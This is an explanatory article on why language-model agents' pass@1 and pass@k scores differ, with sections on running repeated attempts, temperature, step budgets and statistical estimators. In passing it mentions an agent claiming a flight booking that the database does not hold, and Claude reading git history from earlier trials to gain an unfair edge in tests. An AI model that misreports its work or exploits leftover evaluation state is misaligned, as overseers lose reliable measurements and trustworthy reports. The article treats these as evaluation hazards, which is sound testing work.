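# The gap between pass@1 and pass@k in language-model agents: missing capacity or unused sampling diversity

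## What pass@1 and pass@k measure when an agent does a task

Pass@1 and pass@k are success rates for systems whose results can vary between attempts at the same task. Pass@1 is the expected share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the expected share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers first used these metrics for models that write short programs. They now also use them for language-model agents, which work through a task over many steps and may search files, run commands or change database records.

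An agent's pass@1 and pass@k often differ widely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. The gap is pass@k minus pass@1, which for this agent is 18.5 percentage points at k = 5. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such a gap.

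### Agents, graders and chance

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called the scaffold (some developers write "harness") gives it tools and feeds their output back to it. The model reads the task and chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The loop ends when the agent finishes or reaches the interaction budget T, the maximum number of steps it may take. An attempt is one complete run, from a fresh start to a graded end. A trajectory is the record of an attempt's messages, actions and observations.

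Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the scaffold and model together, because the scaffold determines what the model can see and do. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, on the same tasks in two scaffolds, and its pass@1 was 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other.

A grader marks each finished attempt as a success or a failure. The grader may be a person or another language model, but for agents it is often code that checks the final state of the environment. This is safer than trusting the agent's closing message, since an agent can report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Graders also make mistakes, and a failed attempt marked as a success is a false positive.

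Attempts at the same task differ because language models generate text by random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more. In an agent, one unusual draw can change a tool call, the observation that comes back, and everything after it. Sampling diversity is how much the trajectories of repeated attempts differ.

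For example, in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the model Qwen3-32B tried twice to repair the same component of Django, a web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, whose path it had assumed, and inserted its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. Both ran at temperature 0, where the software should always take the most likely token, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still leave some randomness.

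Two kinds of training change how often an agent succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce worked examples, which for an agent are usually whole successful trajectories. The examples can come from human experts or another model. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. It needs no demonstrations, but if the only reward is for success, the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reinforce. The base model is the model before the training step under study.

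### Three averages over the same tasks

The analysis below is based on the per-task success probability p, the chance that one attempt by a given agent on a given task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that p measures difficulty relative to a particular agent and grader, so another agent may have a quite different p on the same task.

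If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all of them succeed with probability p^k. Averaging over the tasks gives three figures:

- pass@1 = average of p
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = average of p^k

Some papers call pass@k "coverage". *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, read "pass hat k", which measures consistency. When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

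The attempts must be independent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, states that pass^k describes k fresh attempts only if they are independent and identically distributed for a given task and a fixed configuration. Attempts are not independent if the agent remembers its last failure or finds the database as the last attempt left it. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate all three averages from a limited number of runs, using a formula that corrects for the limited number.

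With unlimited attempts, pass@k would approach the share of tasks on which p is above zero. A study runs a limited number of attempts, so it can report only the measured boundary, which is the set of tasks the agent solved at least once in those attempts.

### From code samples to whole runs

The forerunner of pass@k counted trials in an ordered search rather than independent attempts. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into C++ line by line, with up to 100 candidate translations for each line. The system tried combinations of candidates in order of probability, compiled each program and ran it on test cases. It never repeated a program and could use earlier compiler errors to guide later trials. The measure was "success rate at B", the fraction of programs solved within B trials, and the best method reached 44.7% at B = 100.

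Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave pass@k its present form. They drew 200 separate samples per problem from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and ran unit tests on each sample. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. They reported single-sample success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of the problems. By the formula above, five samples would solve the 0.17 problem 61% of the time and the 0.005 problem 2.5% of the time. A hundred samples would almost certainly solve the 0.17 problem and would solve the 0.005 problem 39% of the time.

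In that work a sample was one short function, but for agents it is an entire run. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, each trial is a full conversation between an agent with database tools and a second language model that plays a customer. The grader checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study on SWE-bench Verified, agents made 1.88 million tool calls over 60,000 attempts, or about 31 calls per attempt.

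The same formulas apply when an agent does a task, but p now depends on a long chain of decisions. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, all of which must go right, and each has a 0.95 probability of doing so. Then p is only about 0.21. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real agents. The base model assigned fairly ordinary probabilities to a trained agent's single actions, but it assigned far lower probabilities to the agent's complete successful trajectories than the trained model did.

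The interaction budget also affects p. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it may search only once per attempt, more attempts will not make up for the missing second search. The paper therefore uses the notation pass@(k,T), which states both the number of attempts, k, and the interaction budget, T.

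### Three agents with the same pass@1

Three hypothetical agents each have a pass@1 of 30%. The even agent has p = 0.3 on every task. The all-or-nothing agent has p = 1 on 30% of tasks and p = 0 on the rest. The mixed agent has p = 1 on 10% of tasks, p = 0.5 on 40% and p = 0 on the remaining 50%.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Gap at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30% | 83% | 0.2% | 53 points |
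| All-or-nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Mixed | 30% | 49% | 11% | 19 points |

For the mixed agent, the tasks it always solves add 10 points to pass@5. The tasks with p = 0.5 add 40% × (1 − 0.5^5), or 38.75 points, and the rest add nothing.

The gap depends on how p, the agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt, varies across tasks, and pass@1 gives only the average of p. At k = 2, each task contributes 1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p) to the gap. Averaged over tasks, this equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, where m is pass@1, so for a given pass@1, more spread means a smaller gap. At any k, a task with p = 0 or p = 1 adds nothing. The tasks that add most have p = 0.5 at k = 2, about 0.33 at k = 5, and about 0.05 at k = 100, so the gap at large k depends heavily on tasks that the agent seldom solves.

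Popular explanations tend to ignore differences in the success rate p between tasks. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) calculates that an agent with a 70% success rate has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. This is correct for one task, or for a set of tasks that all have p = 0.7, but the same calculation can be badly wrong for a benchmark average. If p were the same on every task, the coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, which is much closer to the mixed agent than to the even one.

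Real agents with nearly equal pass@1 can also differ greatly in reliability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31% and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had 57.37%, a difference well within the error bars. But Astra solved 46.89% of the tasks on all 20 attempts (pass^20), while Kimi-K3 solved 17.60%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, so it must have solved most of them on some attempts but not all. *Bank-World* reports how many tasks each agent passed never, sometimes or always, though for only 25 tasks with eight attempts each. An agent built on Google's Gemini never fully passed 6 tasks, passed 19 on some attempts and passed none on all eight. For an agent built on Anthropic's Opus, the counts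 were 8, 11 and 6.

### Two explanations of the gap

One possible explanation for why an agent fails at a task in one attempt and solves it in another is unused diversity, meaning that the agent already produces correct solutions among its samples but gives them too little probability. Lee (2026) argues for a view of this kind in *Capable but Unreliable*, which examined 22 models that had each tried 108 tool-use tasks three times. Of the 2,286 pairs of model and task with three complete runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Lee reasons that a model that cannot do a task should fail at it consistently, so a lack of ability does not explain the failures in the mixed group. Bjarnason and colleagues likewise interpret a large gap as a sign that the agent could solve many tasks but needs several tries to find the right path.

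The other answer is missing capacity, meaning that the agent cannot do the task in any useful sense or cannot tell a right path from a wrong one. On this account, an occasional success may be a lucky run that the agent could neither recognise nor repeat at will. Pass@k still counts that run because the grader checks every attempt. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best of k samples. A user without those tests needs a selector, another way to pick one of the k attempts. A further-trained version of Codex scored 77.5% when the oracle picked from 100 samples, 44.5% when the pick was the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, and 37.7% with a single sample. These figures are for short programs, not agents, but they show how much of the gain from extra samples can be lost without the grader.

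What developers should work on depends on which explanation is right. If the agent can already produce correct solutions, developers can try to recover them by changing how it samples, building a better selector, or training it to favour what it now does rarely. Otherwise, they need a stronger model. Zhai and colleagues raise the same issue for training. A rise in pass@1 from 30% to 60% could mean that the agent has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves those it used to solve occasionally. They argue that if reinforcement learning mostly makes occasional successes more reliable, the base model limits what the agent can solve, and developers should focus on pre-training and data.

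The difference between pass@1 and pass@k also affects how to read a test that allows one attempt per task. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 51.70% and a pass@20 of 89.35% on Li and colleagues' business tasks, so it fails about half the time on single attempts but leaves only about one task in nine unsolved after twenty. Pass@20 is the relevant figure for someone who can reliably check for success and discard failed attempts without consequences, while pass@1 is the relevant figure for a shop that lets the agent issue refunds unsupervised.

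## Setting up repeated attempts

The formulas for pass@k assume k independent attempts by the same agent under the same conditions. Evaluation software doesn't guarantee this by default. Runs can share files, servers and stored model responses, and some software silently retries failed steps. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the first run where an attempt begins and ends, and which conditions may change between attempts.

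### Where an attempt begins and ends

A fresh start requires a clean copy of the environment and no memory of earlier attempts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each run started with the same code in its own container (an isolated software environment), and nothing carried over between runs. Within a run, the agent could train and score up to 40 versions of the program before leaving its best one for the final grading. These experiments count as a single attempt because the agent sees the result of each before starting the next.

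Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a standard agent with an option to retry within a run. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes this option, called "attempts". When it is set to 3, Inspect scores each submission and, if it is wrong, lets the agent continue and submit again, up to three submissions in total. The agent retries with its failed work and the rejection in its context, which may help it or may keep it on a bad approach that a fresh start would have avoided. Either way, the success rate after three submissions is not pass@3. To estimate pass@3, the evaluator leaves "attempts" at its default of 1 and repeats the whole task in separate runs, which Inspect calls epochs.

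A crash during a run also does not start a new attempt. UK AISI's software can resume from the last checkpoint with the agent's messages and saved files restored, or restart the task if no checkpoint exists. But it isn't always clear whether a crash is the agent's fault. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Some models begin by installing many data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. An evaluator who reran every out-of-memory crash as an infrastructure fault would hide this difference between models. It is safer to decide in advance which crashes to rerun, for example by rerunning an attempt if a server fails and counting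 it as a failure if the agent exhausts its memory.

### Independence and what may vary

Caching model responses can make repeated attempts identical. To save money, Inspect can store each response and return it when the same request is made again. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, a stored response is by default reused only within the same epoch, so a second epoch gets newly generated text. If the evaluator turns this default off, the second attempt starts with the same request as the first and gets the same reply. It then repeats the first attempt for as long as the tools return the same output. Five identical attempts would give a pass@5 equal to pass@1, even if newly generated attempts would have solved more tasks.

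Leftover files can raise the success rate instead. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by previous trials. Later attempts succeed more often than a first attempt would, which makes the gap between pass@1 and pass@k look larger than it is.

Temporary conditions that affect several attempts at once make the gap look smaller. Suppose a task needs a website that is down on half of days, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time when the site is up. Its pass@1 is 30%. If it makes five attempts on five randomly chosen days, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If it makes all five on one randomly chosen day, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or 49%, because half the time the site is down and all five fail. The expected pass@1 is the same in both cases, but the gap at k = 5 falls from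 53 points to 19.

Test conditions change over time. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though it has not measured the effect formally. It recommends running coding evaluations at several times and on several days. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used hosted models and point out that the provider can change the model build, load or routing at any time. A model name can also be an alias that later points to a newer version, so a dated version name is safer where the provider offers one.

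Hardware limits affect p even when they are the same for every attempt. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the strictest one. Raising the cap to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and changes in the success rate were within noise. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory.

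The replies from τ-bench's simulated customers also vary. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 tasks. On the hardest of these, which the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. Some of that rise may be chance, since an agent with a success probability of 0.2 fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Still, zero successes in five runs was poor evidence that the agent couldn't do those tasks.

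Some researchers remove variation from the environment so that only the model's own variation remains. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave its agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. *ContractBench* (2026) went further by using a simulated clock, fixed random seeds for the environment and temperature 0. Of its 733 model-task pairs, 86.6% gave the same result on every run. Most of the rest involved a few tasks with tight time or rate limits, where the agents' strategies still differed between runs.

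Which conditions to fix depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. To find out whether a model has unused sampling diversity, it makes sense to keep the tools and the simulated customer the same across attempts, so that the gap reflects the model's choices. To predict how often retries will help in real use, the evaluator should let the environment vary as it would there, and spread out the attempts so that they don't all run under the same conditions.

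### The interaction budget

The interaction budget T needs the same care. Zhai and colleagues define pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. If p_T is the chance that one such attempt succeeds on a given task, then

- pass@(k,T) = average of 1 − (1 − p_T)^k

At T = 0 the agent must answer without tools, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k for a single answer.

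More attempts cannot always replace more steps. In the film-director question, the second search depends on the first, so an agent with one search per attempt can't search for the name it finds. If it also can't recall or guess the missing fact, p_1 is zero, and so is 1 − (1 − p_1)^k for every k.

Zhai and colleagues tested an agent on 100 questions of this type, known as bridge questions, with 64 attempts per question at each value of T. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, before any further training.

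| Searches allowed (T) | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 50.9% | 65.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% |

Limiting the agent to one search per attempt mattered much less than the film example suggests. The agent still solved 67 of the 100 questions at least once, probably in large part because each question came with only ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence, so one search could find the second fact directly. Allowing a second search added nine solved questions at k = 64, so the limit did matter for some questions. It would presumably matter more on the open web, where one search is less likely to find the second fact by luck.

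A larger T can also make single attempts worse. On a second set of 100 questions, which ask the agent to compare two things, the same model's pass@1 fell from 31.6% at T = 2 to 18.6% at T = 5. Its pass@64 was 82% at both limits, so the gap grew from 50 points to 63 with no change to the model. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) can never fall as T rises, but the proof assumes that a larger limit leaves the agent's successful short attempts unchanged. They ran separate attempts for each T, and agents may behave differently when they have room to continue. The tighter limit may have made the agent answer when it would otherwise have kept searching and confused itself.

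Running every task once under a high limit and calculating the scores for smaller budgets from the records takes less compute. *OfficeTown* (2026) did this for 406 tasks with a limit of 48 turns. A run received its final score at budget T if it had ended within T turns, and zero otherwise. The resulting curves cannot fall as the budget increases. They show how soon an agent finishes under the high limit, but not how it would act under a lower one.

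A tight step budget can look like missing capacity, because an agent that runs out of steps gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how to solve the task. *DetourBench* (2026) allows the agent 1.5 times as many steps as each task's known shortest solution. Of 99 failures, 95 used up the budget. Only 7.6% of the steps in those failures were repeated or invalid, so the agents were mostly still trying new, valid actions when they ran out. These runs don't show how many of the 95 would have succeeded with more steps, because the multiplier was always 1.5.

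It helps to record why each attempt ended, as *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) did. In one group of ten runs with the agent's full history available, seven stopped at the 24-turn limit, even though average task completion was 83%. It also helps to calculate the most any agent could achieve within T, as Zhu and colleagues did for their tasks. The advantage of trained agents over their base models shrank at small T, and they wanted to know whether the tasks had become impossible. The trained agents had no clear advantage even where there was plenty of room below this upper bound.

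### Sixty thousand attempts at the same 500 tasks

The coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues shows how much results vary between runs of the same set-up. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal program that the researchers wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran at the model developer's recommended temperature and again at temperature 0, making 12 configurations. The researchers ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories and 25.58 billion tokens.

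The table gives pass@1 for each configuration, with the standard deviation of the ten single-run scores.

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
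| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran two agents once each could easily mistake a random difference of two or three points for progress. At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true 2-point difference in pass@1 takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

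Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. The standard deviation was the same or higher at temperature 0 in all six pairings, though ten runs are too few to show that it rose. Two runs of the same task did diverge later at temperature 0. The median position of the first differing token moved from 5 at temperature 1.0 to 56 at temperature 0 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. Even then, runs typically diverged within the first few percent of the trajectory. This first difference in wording may not be the decision that determines the outcome, since two runs can phrase the same plan differently and only later act differently.

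The coding agent mentioned earlier, with a gap of 18.5 points at k = 5, was DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a smaller gap of 12.7 points, between a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%, and its pass^5 was 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models solve tasks more consistently, but Devstral-2's results in the other scaffold complicate that interpretation.

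In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 rose from 35.4% at pass@1 to about 60% at pass@5. This 24.9-point rise was the largest in the study. (The introduction and conclusion call 24.9 points the largest difference between the best and worst case, but this can't be the difference between pass@5 and pass^5, which is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview, or 52.9 − 15.5.) Devstral-2 still solved fewer tasks with five attempts in R2E-Gym than with one attempt in nano-agent, so many of the tasks it failed five times in R2E-Gym must have been within its reach.

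The scaffolds also differed in interaction budget. The researchers allowed up to 500 tool calls per run in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym, so the lower T may explain part of Devstral-2's drop. It can't explain all the differences between the scaffolds, because the other two models did better in R2E-Gym at their recommended temperatures despite the lower limit. When we use a measured boundary (the tasks an agent solved at least once) to judge missing capacity, we should therefore treat it as specific to the model, scaffold and T.

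### Choosing a temperature

Temperature can greatly change pass@k without changing pass@1. Suppose each of two tasks depends on one choice between two actions, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. The more likely action is correct on the first task, and the less likely one is correct on the second. The agent therefore solves the first task with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, which gives an average pass@1 of 50% and pass@5 of 96%. At temperature 0.5 the action probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and at an ideal temperature 0 they become 1 and 0. The agent then always solves the first task and never the second, so pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%.

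Whether pass@1 rises or falls with temperature depends on how often the model's most likely choice is right. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, pass@1 was 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at 0, a difference far larger than the run-to-run noise. In R2E-Gym the drop was 15 points. Devstral-2's pass@1 hardly changed in either scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration improves DeepSWE-preview's problem-solving. This is plausible, since randomness may make the agent less likely to repeat a failing action within a run. But the model may also work badly at a temperature far from the one its developers recommend, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

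Real agents at temperature 0 do not behave like the ideal one in the example. Devstral-2, for instance, has a gap of 24.9 points. The remaining differences between attempts depend partly on the server and may change when the provider changes its hardware, so temperature 0 is a poor choice for measuring sampling diversity. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, also found that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0 when reasoning is on. Fixing the random seed is not a general substitute, because most providers either don't offer that control or, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes, don't keep results repeatable when their infrastructure changes.

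For most purposes, it is sensible to sample at the temperature at which people will use the agent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses 1.0 for this reason, since most providers default to it. Pass@1 and pass@k should also come from the same set of attempts. If pass@1 comes from runs at temperature 0 and pass@k from runs at 1.0, the gap between them also includes the effect of changing the temperature. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, this mistake would increase the gap at k = 5 from 18.5 points to 33.7.

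## Estimating the gap from a limited number of runs

For each task, an evaluator observes that c of n runs succeeded, but not p itself. These counts give an unbiased estimate of pass@k for any k up to n. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires an assumption about the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved, and the two explanations of the gap differ on those tasks.

### From counts to pass@k

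Suppose an agent has made n runs of a task. These contain C(n,k) different sets of k runs, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each set is a sample of what could have happened if the agent had made only k attempts. A set contains no success only if all its runs come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n−c,k) such sets. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore

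- estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator and proved that it is unbiased, or right on average. This holds because any given set of k independent runs has probability (1 − p)^k of failing completely, so the expected share of sets in which every run fails is the same, even though the sets overlap. Averaging the estimate over tasks gives the benchmark's pass@k, and subtracting the average of c/n gives the gap.

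With 10 runs and 2 successes, there are 252 possible sets of five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

Putting c/n in place of p in the original formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, or 0.672, but Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to drawing five runs from the ten with replacement. The same run can come up twice, so the five draws contain only about 4.1 different runs on average.

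For a task with p = 0.2, the shortcut gives the true pass@5 of 0.672 when the agent succeeds exactly twice in ten runs. But the number of successes varies from one set of ten runs to another, and the table shows the possible results.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often, if p = 0.2 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
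| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 or more | 12.1% | 0.976 to 1 | 0.922 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The shortcut is almost 8 points too low on average. Because (1 − x)^k curves upward, chance errors in c/n raise its average value and make failure look more likely than it is. The bias shrinks as n grows, so an agent can appear to improve only because someone ran it more often. Chen and colleagues found that some of the bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

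The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c,k) / C(n,k), the share of sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues used the estimators for both pass@k and pass^k with their ten runs per task. The shortcut for pass^k, (c/n)^k, is too high on average, whereas the shortcut for pass@k is too low.

Computing these ratios directly can cause numerical problems because the binomial coefficients can be very large. C(200,100), for example, has 59 digits. Multiplying the terms (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n is easier and gives the same ratio. In the example above, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), which equals 56/252.

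The evaluator needs at least k runs per task to estimate pass@k, and preferably more. With exactly k runs, the estimate for each task is 1 if the agent ever solved it and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky run can change it from 0 to 1. For a task the agent solves with probability 0.2 on each run, the standard deviation of the pass@5 estimate is 0.47 with five runs and 0.29 with ten.

The evaluator must also fix n in advance. Stopping each task at its first success saves money but inflates c/n. For a task with p = 0.5, the average c/n would be 0.69.

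### Reading the counts from a published curve

The unbiased estimator makes a published pass@k curve more informative than it looks. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early scaffold for coding agents, reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks. Pass@1 through pass@6 were 17.94%, 23.89%, 27.35%, 29.67%, 31.33% and 32.67%.

One can work backwards from these percentages to the number of tasks at each success count. With six runs, pass@6 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, so it solved 98 tasks and never solved the other 202. Only tasks with exactly one success count for less at k = 5 than at k = 6, and each counts as 5/6 instead of 1. Pass@5 corresponds to 94 tasks, four fewer than pass@6, so 24 tasks had exactly one success. Repeating this step for smaller k gives the remaining counts.

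| Successes in six runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 202 | 24 | 15 | 19 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

These add up to 323 successes, which matches the six single-run scores. Those scores ranged only from 17.33% to 18.67%, yet the agent solved 78 of the 300 tasks in some runs but not others.

The same counts also put an upper bound on the expected gain from a seventh run. Each extra run adds less on average than the one before it, because earlier runs have already solved some of the tasks it could solve. The sixth run added 1.3 points, so the best estimate is that a seventh would add no more than that.

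### Intervals that resample tasks

An interval for the gap should usually reflect chance in both the outcomes of the runs and the choice of tasks in the benchmark. The bootstrap is a standard way to include both. For the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the evaluator draws 300 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all six runs of each drawn task together, and calculates pass@1, pass@k and the gap. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. If several tasks come from the same software project, it is safer to draw whole projects, because an agent that struggles with one task from a project may struggle with the others.

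For *SWE-agent*'s counts, this gives approximately the following:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 17.9% | ± 3.5 points |
| pass@5 | 31.3% | ± 5.1 points |
| Gap at k = 5 | 13.4 points | ± 2.8 points |

The gap has the narrowest interval because pass@1 and pass@5 rise and fall together when the mix of tasks changes. Treating them as independent and combining their errors would give ± 6.2 points instead. For the same reason, a comparison of two agents on one benchmark should use the same draw of tasks for both.

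Resampling single runs would understate the uncertainty, because six runs of one task are not six independent pieces of evidence about how the agent handles tasks in general. Treating all 1,800 runs as independent would give an interval of ± 1.8 points for pass@1, about half the correct width.

Even unlimited runs of the same 300 tasks would shrink the interval for pass@1 only from ± 3.5 points to about ± 3.4, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. An evaluator who can do more runs and wants a more precise pass@1 should use them on new tasks. Repeated runs improve the estimate of the gap more than they improve pass@1, and estimating the gap requires at least k runs per task.

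A narrower interval is appropriate if the question is only how the agent would do on the same tasks again. For *SWE-agent*'s pass@1, that interval is about ± 1.1 points. The power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues applies to this kind of question because it uses the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took this approach further, running each pairing they tested 52 times on a single task. Their results describe the spread on that task in detail but can't show how the agents would do on others.

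### A Bayesian alternative

The bootstrap fails when no run succeeds, because every resample then gives a pass@1 of zero and the interval has no width. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian method that avoids this problem. It starts with a prior, a distribution expressing the evaluator's beliefs about p before any runs, and updates it with the results.

Their default prior is uniform, so every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After c successes in n runs, the expected value of p for that task is m = (c + 1)/(n + 2). For a benchmark of N tasks, the method reports

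- estimate = average of m
- standard deviation = (1/N) × √(sum of m(1 − m)/(n + 3))

The formulas also hold for small samples, where the usual normal approximation can give intervals that have no width or go below 0%. The method can handle partial credit and can use results from an earlier version of the model as a more informative prior. To compare two models, the evaluator divides the difference between their estimates by the standard deviation of that difference. A ratio of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the model with the higher estimate is better. This standard deviation reflects only random variation between runs on the tasks tested.

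Hariri and colleagues recommend the Bayesian estimate as a replacement for pass@k when ranking models. They ran eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials per question, and measured how many trials each method needed before its ranking matched the 80-trial ranking and stayed that way. The Bayesian estimate needed an average of 27 trials on one set and 44 on another, compared with about 49 and 70 for the pass@k measures. On the other two sets, the pass@k rankings often never matched.

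This comparison favors the Bayesian estimate because the reference ranking was average accuracy, or pass@1, over all 80 trials, and with a uniform prior the Bayesian estimate always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Pass@8 measures something else, so two models can rank differently on it. The result does show that pass@k needs many more trials to give a stable ranking, but an evaluator who drops pass@k can no longer measure the gap between it and pass@1. The tests used single answers to mathematics questions, not agents.

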